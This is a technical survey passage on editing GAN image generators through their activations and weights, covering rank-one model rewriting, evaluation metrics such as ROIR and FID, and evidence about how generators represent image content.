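Another solution is to use an edited version of the same image as the reference. Zindancıoğlu and Sezgin (2021), in *Perceptually Validated Precise Local Editing for Facial Action Units with StyleGAN*, wanted to change single facial movements, such as lowering the brows. Changing the latent code could also affect the lips, because the two movements often occur together in the training data. They therefore generated the edited face and copied the relevant region of its 32 by 32 feature map into the map of the original face. They selected the region with a mask made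 by clustering activation vectors, using the method of Collins and colleagues. Both images showed the same person in the same lighting, so the copied region brought in little unwanted content. They report no visible seams, because the later layers blend the patch into its surroundings.

Suzuki and colleagues also developed a method for changing the category of a region, which they call label collaging. A generator such as BigGAN has a separate gain γ(c) and offset for every category c and channel. They mix these gains differently at each position:

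new γ = Σ_c W(c) γ(c)

W(c) is the weight of category c at that position, and the weights add up to 1. The offsets change in the same way. Label collaging gave a husky the eyes of a Pomeranian. Like SPADE, it varies the gain and offset from place to place, but it needs no pixel masks because it uses categories that the generator learned from labels for whole images. The effect can spread beyond the chosen region, since changing a feature as large as a dog's face also altered the area around it.

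To edit a real photograph, they first search for a latent code that reproduces it. They compared label collaging with UNIT, a network that learns to translate images between categories. When they changed one breed of dog into another, a classifier's top five guesses left out the target breed for 20.8 per cent of the images made by label collaging and 36.2 per cent of those made by UNIT. The approach is limited to photographs that the generator can reproduce well, which may exclude a particular person's face.

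### Transforming activations for art

Artists often want results unlike the training images. In *Network Bending*, Broad, Fol Leymarie and Grierson (2021) insert an extra operation between two layers of a trained generator. The operation treats each channel as a small greyscale picture and can rotate, stretch, shift or otherwise transform it before passing it to the next layer. According to *Explainability-in-Action* (2025), the idea comes from circuit bending, in which musicians rewire toys and synthesisers to produce unexpected sounds.

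Transforming a single channel usually has little visible effect, so Broad and colleagues transform groups of channels. For each layer, they train a small network to identify a channel from its map alone. The network compresses each map to ten numbers, so channels with similar maps tend to get similar numbers. They then use k-means to cluster the channels by these numbers into three to five groups per layer. Collins and colleagues had clustered activation vectors instead of channels.

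These are some of the results, each from a different group of channels in StyleGAN2:

| Operation on a group of channels | Result |
|---|---|
| Set to zero | skin replaces the eyes |
| Multiply by −1 | the facial features disappear |
| Multiply by 0.1 | the image loses colour |
| Dilate, which spreads high values outwards | the nose grows |

In a church generator, setting one group of channels to zero removed only a small roof behind some trees. Multiplying the same group by 5 removed the trees and changed the shape of the church. Broad and colleagues conclude that ablation alone can miss what a group does, because other channels may compensate for the loss.

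They also used the method to make a video artwork, *Disembodied gaze*, by setting every group in one layer to zero except the group for eyes. The eyes remain intact, surrounded by texture that looks like hair and skin.

Pavlov (2025), in *Controlling the image generation process with parametric activation functions*, changes an operation that the generator already contains. After a convolution, a generator applies a fixed activation function to each number, such as Progressive GAN's division of negative numbers by five. Pavlov replaces these functions in StyleGAN2 and BigGAN with adjustable ones, such as

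min(max(0, x), n)

(x + a · sin(bx)) · σ(x)

The upper function sets negative numbers to zero and caps positive ones at n. In the lower one, a and b set the height and frequency of a wave, and σ(x) is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The user adjusts the settings with sliders and sees the image change immediately.

In StyleGAN2, changes to the mapping network altered the structure of the image. Changes to the early layers of the generator affected both structure and style, and changes to the late layers mostly affected the colours. Changes to BigGAN produced less varied results. The new function applies to every channel and position in a layer, so a user can't single out one feature and has to work by trial and error. Pavlov suggests the tool could teach people how a generator works, but has not yet tested this with users.

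Similar tools are now appearing for newer kinds of generator. *AttentionBender* (2026) applies network bending to the attention maps of a video model. *A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026), a survey of 51 systems, lists painting directly on the feature maps of diffusion models as an opportunity for research. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* describes an existing tool of this kind, in which users paint by changing a diffusion model's activations.

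### Making an edit permanent

A user has to repeat a painted edit for every new image. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) change the generator's weights instead, so that the edit appears in every suitable image it generates afterward.

They treat a layer as a memory that maps keys to values. A key k is the activation vector at one position of the layer's input. If the layer turns 512 channels into 256 with a 3 by 3 convolution, this vector contributes to a 3 by 3 block of the output, which contains 9 × 256 = 2,304 numbers. Those contributions form the value v. The layer's weights, arranged as a table W with 2,304 rows and 512 columns, connect the two:

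v = Wk

The layer computes a value for every position and adds the blocks where they overlap. This is ordinary convolution in a different notation. The notation is useful because similar content has similar keys in different images, so changing the value for one horse's head can also change other horses' heads.

Suppose a user wants the key k* to produce a new value v*. Many changes to W would achieve this, and Bau and colleagues look for the one that disturbs the existing values least. They minimise

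Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖², subject to Wk* = v*

where the sum runs over the keys and values already in use. The solution is

new W = W + Λdᵀ, with d = C⁻¹k* and C = Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ

C records how strongly the channels are active and how they vary together. Λ is a column of 2,304 numbers, and d has 512. Their product changes every row of W by a multiple of the same vector d, which makes it a rank-one change. For a purely linear layer, the constraint also determines Λ:

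Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (d · k*)

#### A worked example

Take a layer that has two input channels, one output number and weights (1, 0). The key (1, 1) produces 1, and the user wants it to produce 6. Suppose the channels vary independently and their mean squared values are 9 and 1, so the first channel is generally much more active.

Dividing each entry of the key by the corresponding average square gives d = (1/9, 1), so d · k* = 10/9. The output must rise by 5, so Λ = 5 / (10/9) = 4.5. The weights change by 4.5 × (1/9, 1) = (0.5, 4.5) and become (1.5, 4.5). The key (1, 1) now produces 6, as required. The output for another key, (2, 0), rises from 2 to 3.

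Without C, the change would be the same for both channels, and the new weights would be (3.5, 2.5). The key (1, 1) would again produce 6, but the output for (2, 0) would rise from 2 to 7. Including C puts most of the change on the less active channel, where it disturbs fewer existing values.

The formula also links rewriting to steering vectors. For any key k, the new weights give

(W + Λdᵀ)k = Wk + (d · k)Λ

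The rewritten layer therefore adds the same block of numbers, Λ, at every position, with a strength that depends on how well the key there matches d. The content of each image thus determines where the change is strong, whereas in painting a user chooses the positions.

#### From one pasted hat to every horse

Real layers also contain non-linear steps and, in StyleGAN2, style channels. Bau and colleagues therefore compute d from the formula but find Λ by gradient descent. Their interface lets a user define an edit in three steps:

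1. Copy a region from a generated image, such as a rider's hat. Its activations at the layer's output supply the new value.
2. Paste it into another image, such as onto a horse's head. The activations at the layer's input there supply the key.
3. Mark similar places in a few more images, such as four other horses' heads. These examples determine the direction d and so how the edit generalises.

The change takes about eight seconds on one graphics card. Afterwards the generator put hats on horses of different types and in different poses, although its training images contained no horses with hats.

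Bau and colleagues compared this method with retraining all the generator's weights on the same edit. They used LPIPS, a score that is lower when two images look more alike, to measure side effects outside the area that was supposed to change.

| Edit, over 10,000 images | Success, rewriting | Success, retraining | Side effects, rewriting | Side effects, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domes become spires | 92.0% | 41.2% | 0.02 | 0.36 |
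| Domes become trees | 48.7% | 10.2% | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Faces smile | 84.4% | 85.8% | 0.04 | 0.40 |

For domes, success is the share of dome pixels that changed to the target, while for faces it is the share of all faces that smile. Because 78.4 per cent of faces already smiled before the edit, rewriting added few smiles. Its main advantage for faces was that it left the rest of the face alone.

It also removed unwanted content more cleanly than ablation did. Some images from a church generator contained text resembling stock-photo watermarks. In 1,000 images, Bau and colleagues counted 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Ablating the 30 channels that best matched the text left 6 at the bottom. Ablating 60 channels left 4 watermarks and began to distort the scene. A rank-one change removed them all. The method removed glasses less thoroughly, and even a rank-three change left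 the side arms and lens distortion in some images.

A rank-one change can also reverse a relationship between distant parts of an image. In a Progressive GAN that generates kitchens, adding a window normally makes reflections on the table brighter. Bau and colleagues prepared 15 pairs of scenes that differed only in whether they had bright windows, and swapped the bright and dim reflections in the target values. After they made a rank-one change to one layer, adding a window made the reflections dimmer.

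The method works best at layers where an activation patch produces nearly the same content alone as within the full map. Bau and colleagues tested this by generating patches in isolation and comparing them with crops from complete images. Layers 6 to 11 of StyleGAN2 and layers from 4 upwards in Progressive GAN suited the method best. The same test could help choose a layer for painting, which also relies on a vector producing the same kind of content in new surroundings.

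Researchers have since used the rank-one update beyond GANs. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applies it to networks that classify photographs. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) recounts an example in which a classifier learns to recognise cars with wooden wheels through the update. ROME, a method for changing individual facts in language models, uses the same formula. *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023) adapts it to add new visual concepts to a text-to-image model.

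## Checking an edit and recognising failures

After painting an eye into an image, a user needs to know whether the eye appeared, whether the rest of the image stayed the same, and whether the result still looks real. Each question needs its own test. An edit that does nothing, for example, leaves the rest of the image unchanged and looks as real as the original.

Most of the tests compare the edited image with the unedited one. In StyleGAN2, both images should be generated with the same latent code and the same noise maps. When Wu and colleagues regenerated faces with the same code but new noise, the hair, skin and background changed slightly, and so did the scores from their attribute classifiers.

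### Did the structure appear?

Looking is enough to check an edit on a handful of images, but for thousands, a segmenter can count the pixels that show the intended class, as in the average causal effect that Bau and colleagues use. More pixels do not always mean a new object, however. In one of their images, inserting door channels enlarged an existing door. Counting separate door regions as well as door pixels would help distinguish an enlarged door from a new one.

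Distorted images can also cause a segmenter to mislabel pixels. It is trained on real photographs and usually gives each pixel the best-fitting class it has, with no class for "badly generated". A smooth, pale smear on a bedroom wall may fit "sky" better than any other class, which would explain the sky the segmenter found in the bedrooms of an older GAN. Strong edits are more likely to distort an image, so a rising pixel count may reflect damage rather than success. Someone should therefore look at a sample of the images behind any high score.

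Classifiers can also be unreliable. Wu and colleagues found that their classifiers gave unexpected predictions when an edit was strong enough to make a face unrealistic, so they set a maximum strength for each edit by eye. The classifiers had also learned gender associations from their training data, so they could miss lipstick on a man or grey hair on a woman.

For this reason, Wu and colleagues measure how far the classifier's logit moves instead of using its yes-or-no answer. The logit is the raw score that the classifier converts to a probability. Probabilities are less useful because they level off near 0 and 1. A rise in the logit from 0 to 2 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but a rise from 4 to 6 lifts it only from 0.982 to 0.998, although the lipstick may have strengthened just as much.

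### Did the rest stay the same?

Oldfield and colleagues measure how local an edit is with a ratio they call ROIR, which divides the change outside the region of interest by the change inside it:

ROIR = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖(1 − M) ∗ (Xᵢ − Xᵢ′)‖ / ‖M ∗ (Xᵢ − Xᵢ′)‖

Xᵢ is an original image and Xᵢ′ is its edited version. The mask M is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and ∗ multiplies pixel by pixel. The bars ‖ ‖ stand for the square root of the summed squares. The result is an average over N images, and lower values are better.

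One study compared six methods on four edits to generated faces, with 10,000 images per edit. SeFa is Shen and Zhou's method. LowRankGAN and ReSeFa look for directions that affect a region marked by the user. *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs* (2022) introduced ReSeFa.

| Method | Eyes | Nose | Open mouth | Smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandA | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| StyleSpace | 1.26 | 1.70 | 1.24 | 2.06 |
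| LowRankGAN | 1.78 | 5.07 | 1.82 | 2.31 |
| ReSeFa | 2.21 | 2.92 | 1.69 | 1.87 |
| GANSpace | 2.80 | 4.89 | 3.25 | 2.44 |
| SeFa | 5.01 | 6.89 | 3.45 | 5.04 |

PandA, the method of Oldfield and colleagues, made the most local edits in every column. This is partly by design, since PandA changes the feature map only at chosen positions, while GANSpace and SeFa find directions that change the whole image. For eyes, its lead over StyleSpace is small compared with the spread between images (0.33 for PandA and 0.70 for StyleSpace). On six finer edits, such as darker eyebrows or a glance to the left, PandA scored 0.41 to 0.80 and StyleSpace 1.50 to 2.52, with 1,000 images per edit.

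Each group ran its own comparison, and the results do not fully agree. *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs* reports that ReSeFa kept its changes inside the region better than earlier methods, but in the table above StyleSpace beats ReSeFa on three of the four edits. Different choices of region, direction and strength probably explain some of the disagreement.

#### What a ratio of 1 means

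A ratio of 1 means that the total change outside the region equals the total change inside it. Such an edit can still be concentrated in the region, because the outside is usually much larger and its change is spread over more pixels. Suppose the eyes cover 5 of 100 pixels and each of those 5 changes by 8 units. The squares add up to 5 × 64 = 320. For a ratio of 1, the squares of the other 95 pixels' changes must also add up to 320, so each changes by about 1.8 units. The eyes then change more than four times as much per pixel as the rest of the face.

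The ratio therefore depends on the size of the region. If all 100 pixels changed equally, the ratio would be √(95/5) ≈ 4.4 for a region of 5 pixels and √(80/20) = 2 for a region of 20. Readers can compare methods within a column of the table, but can't directly compare scores for eyes with scores for noses.

Some change outside the edited region is unavoidable, because each activation vector affects the image beyond its own cell. Measuring a border zone around the region separately would distinguish this spillover from unwanted changes farther away.

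#### Why the two errors belong side by side

A single ratio also doesn't show how strong the edit was. Collins and colleagues instead report the mean squared error inside and outside the region separately. They measured both at many edit strengths and compared their transfer, which replaces the most relevant style channels first, with a version that moves all channels at once in proportion to their relevance. For the same change inside the region, their transfer caused less change outside it, for both faces and bedrooms.

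They also averaged the squared colour differences over 50,000 faces to map where the edits changed the image. Eye and mouth edits stayed local, while nose edits spread slightly to the rest of the face. This fits the ROIR table, where five of the six methods have their worst score for the nose, although the size of the nose region may contribute.

*Unsupervised Region-Based Image Editing of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2024) uses the same pair of errors to compare two diffusion methods, at settings where both change the image by a similar amount overall. Matching the strength matters because a weaker edit nearly always changes less outside the region.

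An edit can even get a perfect locality score by doing almost nothing. Ilyosbekov (2026), in *Localize, Don't Beautify*, asked five commercial image editors to preview cosmetic surgery on synthetic faces and computed

localisation = change inside / (change inside + change outside)

Both changes are average colour differences per pixel, so an even change across the face gives a score of 0.5 whatever the size of the region. When asked to lift the jaw and neck, one editor had a median score of 1.000, the best possible, but it had returned near-copies of the input. Its median change inside the region was only 0.9 units. *PaintBench* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites a rule of thumb that people cannot see a difference of 1 unit or less, while differences of 2 to 10 are visible at a glance.

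*PaintBench* itself combines both kinds of error in one score. Its tasks have exactly one correct answer, such as moving a shape 50 pixels to the right, so each pixel of the result is either right or wrong:

score = correctly edited pixels / (correctly edited + wrongly edited + wrongly changed outside)

If an edit should change 100 pixels, gets 80 of them right and also alters 60 pixels that should have stayed the same, it scores 80 / (80 + 20 + 60) = 0.50. The best of 11 current editing models averaged 17.1 per cent. A painted eye has no single correct version, so this score does not apply directly to GAN edits, and the two errors, missing the intended change and altering what should have stayed the same, have to be reported separately.

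#### When a low ratio is not the goal

A simple way to make any edit local is to cut out the edited region and paste it onto the original image. Ilyosbekov did this with a soft-edged mask. The median localisation score rose from 0.682 to 0.989, and the median change outside the region fell from a visible 3.14 units to an invisible 0.04. The change inside the region fell only from 6.6 units to 6.1.

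As Ilyosbekov points out, the high score then shows only that the pasting worked, not that the editor is good. Pasting can also remove changes that belong to the edit, such as the shadow a painted tree casts outside the mask. Collins and colleagues likewise regard the slight changes around an edited nose as a trade-off, because they reduce control over the single part but make the face more plausible. The lowest ratio is therefore not always the best for an edit.

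#### Side effects on other attributes

Pixel errors do not reveal what has changed. Making the eyes larger may also change their colour, and ROIR counts both as desired change because both lie inside the region. For edits to a named attribute, Wu and colleagues therefore use Attribute Dependency, which measures how much the other attributes change:

mean dependency = E[(1/k) Σᵢ Δlᵢ / σᵢ]

Here Δlᵢ is the size of the change in the logit for attribute i, σᵢ is the standard deviation of that logit over many generated images, and k is the number of other attributes. A second version, the maximum dependency, uses only the largest of the k terms for each image.

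Suppose an edit makes someone's hair grey. The logits for wrinkles, glasses and smiling change by 1.2, 0.1 and 0.6, and their standard deviations are 2, 1 and 3. Dividing each change by its standard deviation gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, so the mean dependency is 0.3 and the maximum is 0.6. The maximum is useful because one serious side effect may raise the mean only slightly when many other attributes are unaffected.

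To compare methods fairly, Wu and colleagues gave every edit the same effect on its target:

1. Choose faces that show the target attribute weakly or not at all.
2. Set a goal for the change in the target's logit, between a quarter of a standard deviation and a full one.
3. Search for the strength that reaches this goal to within 5 per cent of a standard deviation, by repeatedly halving the range of possible strengths.
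4. Measure the changes in all other attributes.

The comparison used the same 3,000 images for every method. It also included a control group that received new noise maps but no edit, which shows how much the classifiers' scores vary without an edit. A dependency is evidence of a side effect only if it is higher than the control group's.

The measure covers only attributes that have a classifier, so it would miss a background change such as a picture moving on the wall behind someone. It can also miss a change in the person's identity. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the faces before and after each edit with FaceNet, a face recognition network, and found that editing single style channels changed identity less than GANSpace and InterFaceGAN did.

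### Does the image still look real?

Researchers usually check edits with FID, but it is a weak test for this purpose. On faces, the part transfer method of Collins and colleagues and feature blending both scored 5.4, even though the feature blending results were visibly misaligned.

The reason lies partly in how FID works. It passes every image through Inception-V3, a network that learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, and records 2,048 features. It then reduces each set of images to the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, give the formula, where r stands for the real images and g for the generated ones:

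FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(Σᵣ^½ Σ_g Σᵣ^½)^½)

Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, the formula becomes the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose that feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in real images, with most values close to 10. If half the generated images have the value 8 and the other half 12, their mean and standard deviation are also 10 and 2, so the distance is 0 even though none of them has a typical value.

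FID can also rise when nothing is wrong with the individual images. Removing the trees from every picture of a church would make the set less like real photographs of churches, even if each edit was clean. Lee and Kim found a similar effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where using more denoising steps improved the images according to ImageReward, which scores images individually, but raised the FID. About two thirds of the increase lay along one direction in the feature space, which they linked to simpler, single-subject compositions that were less like the cluttered photographs in the reference set.

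FID has a further problem with faces. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) summarises research showing that FID is sensitive to how well generated images match the mix of ImageNet classes. FFHQ, the usual face dataset, differs greatly from that mix, and on it FID underrates diffusion models compared with human judgement.

Recent attempts to train generators directly on this distance show that it can be a poor measure of visible quality. *AdvFD* (2026) describes learned noise that added clearly visible artefacts to images but improved their FID from 3.31 to 2.56. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports a one-step generator with an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet. It also finds that the best generators now score better than real validation photographs, although their images can still be clearly told apart from real ones.

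FID can still reveal a gross failure. Oldfield and colleagues computed it for the same six methods and four edits as in the ROIR table. Of the 24 scores, 23 lie between 28.9 and 31.7, so FID barely separates methods whose ROIR for eyes ranges from 1.04 to 5.01. The remaining score, for GANSpace's open-mouth edit, is 46.85, which suggests that this edit damaged the images or made them unusual.

Asking people to judge an edit is slower but more direct. Bau and colleagues collected 20,000 judgements on whether their repaired images looked more realistic than the faulty originals, and the raters agreed with FID. A rater who sees both versions can notice a misaligned nose that would not show up in an average over thousands of images. For faces, an identity score can supplement these judgements. *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs* reports FID, the error outside the edited region and identity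 similarity together.

### Are the labels right?

An edit can also fail because someone gave the vector or channel the wrong label. Bau and colleagues tested their automatic labels on the 512 channels of one layer in a living-room generator. They showed crowd workers the images that activated each channel most strongly, with the active patches highlighted, and asked for a description of one or two words. The workers gave five to nine answers per channel, 3,728 in total.

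| Result | Channels |
|---|---|
| Examined | 512 |
| At least half of the answers used the same word | 201 |
| Of those 201, the segmenter also gave a confident label | 154 |
| Of those 154, the segmenter's label was the people's own word | 104 |
| Of those 154, most raters called the segmenter's label accurate | 149 |

When the segmenter confidently labelled a channel that people could also name, the label was right 97 per cent of the time. Most of the labels that differed from people's word were near misses, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". The segmenter gave no confident label to 47 of the 201 channels that people could name, in some cases because it had no matching class. People did not agree on a word for the other 311 channels, so the check cannot show whether any labels the segmenter gave them were right.

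The five labels that raters rejected show a weakness in the check. The raters saw only the 20 images with the highest activation, while the segmenter's labels came from 1,000 images. One channel seemed to stand for sofas in the top 20 but responded mostly to ceilings in the larger sample. In such a case, the raters may be wrong to reject the segmenter's label.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, test whether a label describes a channel's activity across all inputs. Showing people a random selection of images would be expensive, so they choose the most informative images and correct for that choice statistically, which cuts the cost by a factor of about 30. Automatic scores also need checking. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found that many common measures of label quality hardly change even after massive changes to the labels.

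Herdt and Maass named the displays of activation vectors themselves, and a similar check would suit these displays. Several people would name each display independently, and a vector would enter the library only if at least half of them agreed.

### Common failures

If a painted vector produces the wrong structure in StyleGAN2, the vector may be badly chosen, or the later style channels may have altered its effect. To tell which, one can keep the painted feature map fixed and change only the later style channels. If the structure changes, the style channels are at least partly responsible.

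The table's suggestion to use small blocks against stretching comes from Herdt and Maass's experiments with displays. Most of the other remedies are based on the likely cause of the failure and still need testing.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The structure stretches across the painted area | The vector is non-tileable and needs contrast around it | Paint blocks of 2 or 3 positions on a side, or copy a whole region from another image |
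| The same vector produces a different structure in another image | StyleGAN2's later style channels come from the new image's w | Try the vector in several images before adding it to the library, or use a generator without later inputs |
| One tissue image shows two stains | The vector carries the stain of the image it came from | Keep a separate library for each stain |
| A shadow remains after its object has gone | The edit changes only the chosen positions | Edit the area of the shadow as well |
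| Artefacts appear where someone added a vector | The vector does not suit the activations there, or the edit is too strong | Reduce the strength, or choose a place where the structure normally occurs |
| Nothing appears | The surroundings do not suit the structure, as with a door in the sky | Choose a more plausible place, or replace the whole vector instead of a few channels |
| The segmenter finds classes that make no sense in the scene | The image is distorted | Look at the images and weaken the edit |

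## What the interventions show about the generator's internal representation

Most of the experiments so far aimed to edit images, but they also give evidence about how a generator represents the content of its images. Interventions are stronger evidence than matches between channels and objects, which are only correlations. However, papers often illustrate interventions with just a few pictures, which show that an effect can occur but not how often.

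In a Progressive GAN, every feature map must contain all the information needed for the image, because the later layers receive no other input. Bau and colleagues therefore ask how the information is encoded, for example whether particular channels represent doors.

### Layers divide the work

Bau and colleagues matched channels to classes in all 14 convolutional layers of a Progressive GAN trained on living rooms. In the first layer, almost no channels matched objects, and the only two that stood out matched the ceiling weakly. Many channels in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or parts of objects, and from layer 10 on, most matches were with materials, edges and colours.

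These are correlations, and grid resolution explains some of the pattern. The first layer has only 4 by 4 positions, each covering a sixteenth of the image, so a channel there could not match the outline of a lamp even if it determined where the lamp goes.

When Suzuki and colleagues blended dogs, the first layer affected body shape and later layers affected fur. They saw the same split when they changed the category of a region. Changing it only at the first layer altered the ridge line of a mountain, while changing it at all the other layers altered local detail, such as the look of lava. The evidence for both findings is a handful of pictures.

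Härkönen and colleagues replaced BigGAN's latent code with that of another image from a chosen layer onwards. The later the starting layer, the more the changes were limited to fine details of style. StyleGAN's training sometimes feeds different codes to different layers, which could make the layers specialise in this way, but BigGAN's training does not. The specialisation therefore does not depend on this technique, although Härkönen and colleagues judged BigGAN's layers to be less cleanly separated than StyleGAN's.

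StyleSpace provides the best quantitative support. Wu and colleagues found that most style channels with local effects are in several middle layers, with hardly any in the early or late ones. This is more than a correlation, because their gradient maps measure a channel's effect on the image. The result agrees with the peak in the middle layers of Progressive GAN.

All of these generators are convolutional. In the transformer GANs that Hyun and colleagues studied, later stages rewrote much of their input, so the division may not hold in those models.

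### Reading the layout from activation vectors

If activation vectors record what stands where, a simple calculation should recover the outlines of objects from them. Xu and Zheng (2021), in *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried a purely linear one. They enlarge every feature map to the size of the image and stack the maps, which gives each pixel one long vector x with the values of all channels in all hidden layers. Each class k has a list of weights tₖ, and its score at the pixel is a dot product:

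score of class k = tₖ · x

The pixel receives the label of the class with the highest score. In an invented example with two channels, the weights are (2, −1) for "eye" and (0, 1) for "fur". The vector (3, 1) scores 5 for eye and 1 for fur, so the pixel is labeled eye. The vector (1, 4) scores −2 for eye and 4 for fur, so the pixel is labeled fur. Doubling a vector doubles both scores and leaves the label unchanged, so the label depends only on the vector's direction.

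Xu and Zheng learned the weights from 51,200 generated images that a segmenter had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 more. For comparison, they trained two non-linear readers, small convolutional networks that can also use neighbouring positions. The table gives the mean IoU over all classes, in per cent, first for the linear reader and then for the better of the two non-linear ones.

| | Faces | Bedrooms | Churches |
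|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 65.5 / 66.5 | 33.2 / 34.3 | 51.3 / 53.0 |
| StyleGAN | 69.1 / 70.5 | 39.9 / 43.3 | 35.4 / 37.8 |
| StyleGAN2 | 79.7 / 81.0 | 53.9 / 55.8 | 37.7 / 38.7 |

The linear reader scores close to the non-linear one in every case, with the largest gap for StyleGAN's bedrooms. Where scores are low, they are low for both readers, so the linear form is not the main cause. Rare classes and inconsistent labels from the segmenter are more likely causes.

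The reader also needs few labelled images. These are the scores for StyleGAN2, averaged over five runs for the small sets:

| Labelled images | Faces | Bedrooms | Churches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.6 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 64.8 | 36.5 | 24.2 |
| 8 | 68.4 | 38.6 | 26.3 |
| 16 | 70.2 | 42.2 | 27.7 |
| 51,200 | 79.7 | 53.9 | 37.7 |

A single 1024 by 1024 pixel image supplies about a million labelled vectors, but many of them are nearly identical, and an image of one bedroom may not contain every class.

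Xu and Zheng also labeled pixels without training a reader. They scaled each vector to length 1, averaged the vectors of each class over 3,000 faces, and gave every pixel the label of the nearest average. The masks look reasonable in the published pictures, and their errors may come from blurred boundaries between classes. Researchers compute steering vectors in a similar way, starting from the average activation for a concept.

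*DatasetGAN* (2021) extracts much finer masks from StyleGAN, with 34 parts for a face and 32 for a car, after people have labelled a few images. According to De Mitri and colleagues, it predicts the part labels with a three-layer network that processes each pixel's stacked vector separately. The vector at one pixel is therefore enough to identify the part, but *DatasetGAN* does not test whether a linear calculation could also identify it.

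These results are limited evidence about a single activation vector. The stack includes layers close to the output, which already resemble the finished picture, so the readers may get the sharp outlines from those layers. Reading also shows only correlation, so a direction that identifies eyes may not be one that the later layers use to draw them.

Xu and Zheng's editing experiment is a partial causal test. They start from a random latent code and adjust it by gradient descent until the reader's mask matches one that a user has drawn. The resulting images followed the drawn masks. If the reader relied on incidental patterns, the search could have matched the masks without changing the layout of the images. With a reader trained on eight images, the agreement score was 39.4 for faces and 21.7 for bedrooms, compared with 34.3 and 17.3 when a full segmenter guided the search. For churches, the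 segmenter did better, at 23.1 against 19.6. Because the search changes the latent code, the experiment does not show what would happen if someone added the "eye" direction directly to the activations.

### The same door channels in different places

The effect of an edit also depends on what surrounds it. Bau and colleagues set the same 20 door channels to the same values at single positions in layer 4 of a church generator. On buildings, this produced doors whose size, orientation, material and style suited the building. The edit had the most effect where a door was plausible, such as at a window or on bricks. No door appeared in the sky or on trees. Bau and colleagues also measured the average causal effect for each kind of background, which is stronger evidence than a few pictures.

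Bau and colleagues then traced the change through the later layers. At each layer, they divided the change in every channel by that channel's average size, then averaged the results across channels. For example, if one channel averages 2 and changes by 0.5, and another averages 10 and changes by 1, the result is (0.25 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.175. The small change at layer 4 grew as it passed through the network and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, it was stronger near buildings than near trees or sky. The later layers thus treat the same signal differently in different places. The trace does not show how they do this, and the researchers leave the question open.

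One possible mechanism is the step in which Progressive GAN divides negative numbers by five. Suppose the door channels raise a value in the next layer by 4. If the surroundings had set that value to 1, it rises to 5, and the step's output also rises by 4. If they had set it to −6, it rises to −2, but the output rises only from −1.2 to −0.4. The door channels' effect is then five times weaker, and several layers in a row could weaken it further.

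### Painting into any context

The missing doors are relevant to Herdt and Maass's claim that painting with whole activation vectors works in any context. There is good reason to expect this method to work better, because it overwrites all 512 channels in the layer, whereas inserting 20 door channels into the sky leaves 492 that still hold the values for sky.

The neighbouring vectors still affect the result. In Progressive GAN, upsampling turns one painted position into a 2 by 2 block. A 3 by 3 convolution centred on any position in that block takes four of its nine inputs from the block and five from the surroundings. Painting a larger area reduces this influence. A patch of 3 by 3 positions becomes 6 by 6, and after the first convolution the inner 16 of these 36 positions depend only on the painted vector. In StyleGAN2, the later style channels still affect the result however large the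 patch is.

GAN Dissection provides evidence against the general form of the claim. Its search for door channels excluded positions where no door appears even when all 512 channels are set to their average values for doors. These positions apparently included most of the sky, grass and trees. So replacing the whole vector also seems to fail in some places, at least when an averaged vector is used at a single position. A vector from one real door, painted over a larger area, might work better.

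The mixed stains in Herdt and Maass's tissue images support their claim, because the later layers kept a combination of stains that the trained generator does not normally produce. But they did not test the claim quantitatively, and all their examples show tissue, where one tissue type can plausibly lie next to another. A direct test would be to paint complete door vectors into the sky of many church images and count the door pixels for patches of different sizes.

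### Channels or directions

GAN Dissection treats the channel as the basic unit, while the linear reader uses a direction, a fixed pattern across all channels. A single channel is also a direction, with only one non-zero entry, so the disagreement is about whether the meaningful directions line up with individual channels.

The generator's design gives some reason to think that individual channels might be more meaningful than mixtures of them. Real generators apply a non-linear function to each channel separately, and StyleGAN2 also gives each channel its own scaling factor, so individual channels have a special role. In a purely linear generator, one could mix a layer's channels by a rotation, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights and get exactly the same images, so no channel would be more meaningful than any mixture.

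Training doesn't require each channel to have a single meaning. According to *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025), individual neurons aren't trained to represent specific features, but together they form a useful representation. A channel or neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. A common explanation for this, described in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction.

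Two channels can represent three features in this way if the features' directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the second feature is present, with strength 2, the activation vector is (−1, 1.73). Its dot product is about 2 with the second direction and about −1 with each of the others, which identifies the second feature. The first channel alone is not enough to identify it, because the third feature at the same strength would also set that channel to −1. The scheme works as long as few features are present at once.

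Most of the evidence for superposition comes from networks other than GANs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) bases its account on transformers and adds that a layer can contain both neurons with one meaning and neurons with several. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) notes that most such research studies networks that classify or predict rather than generate.

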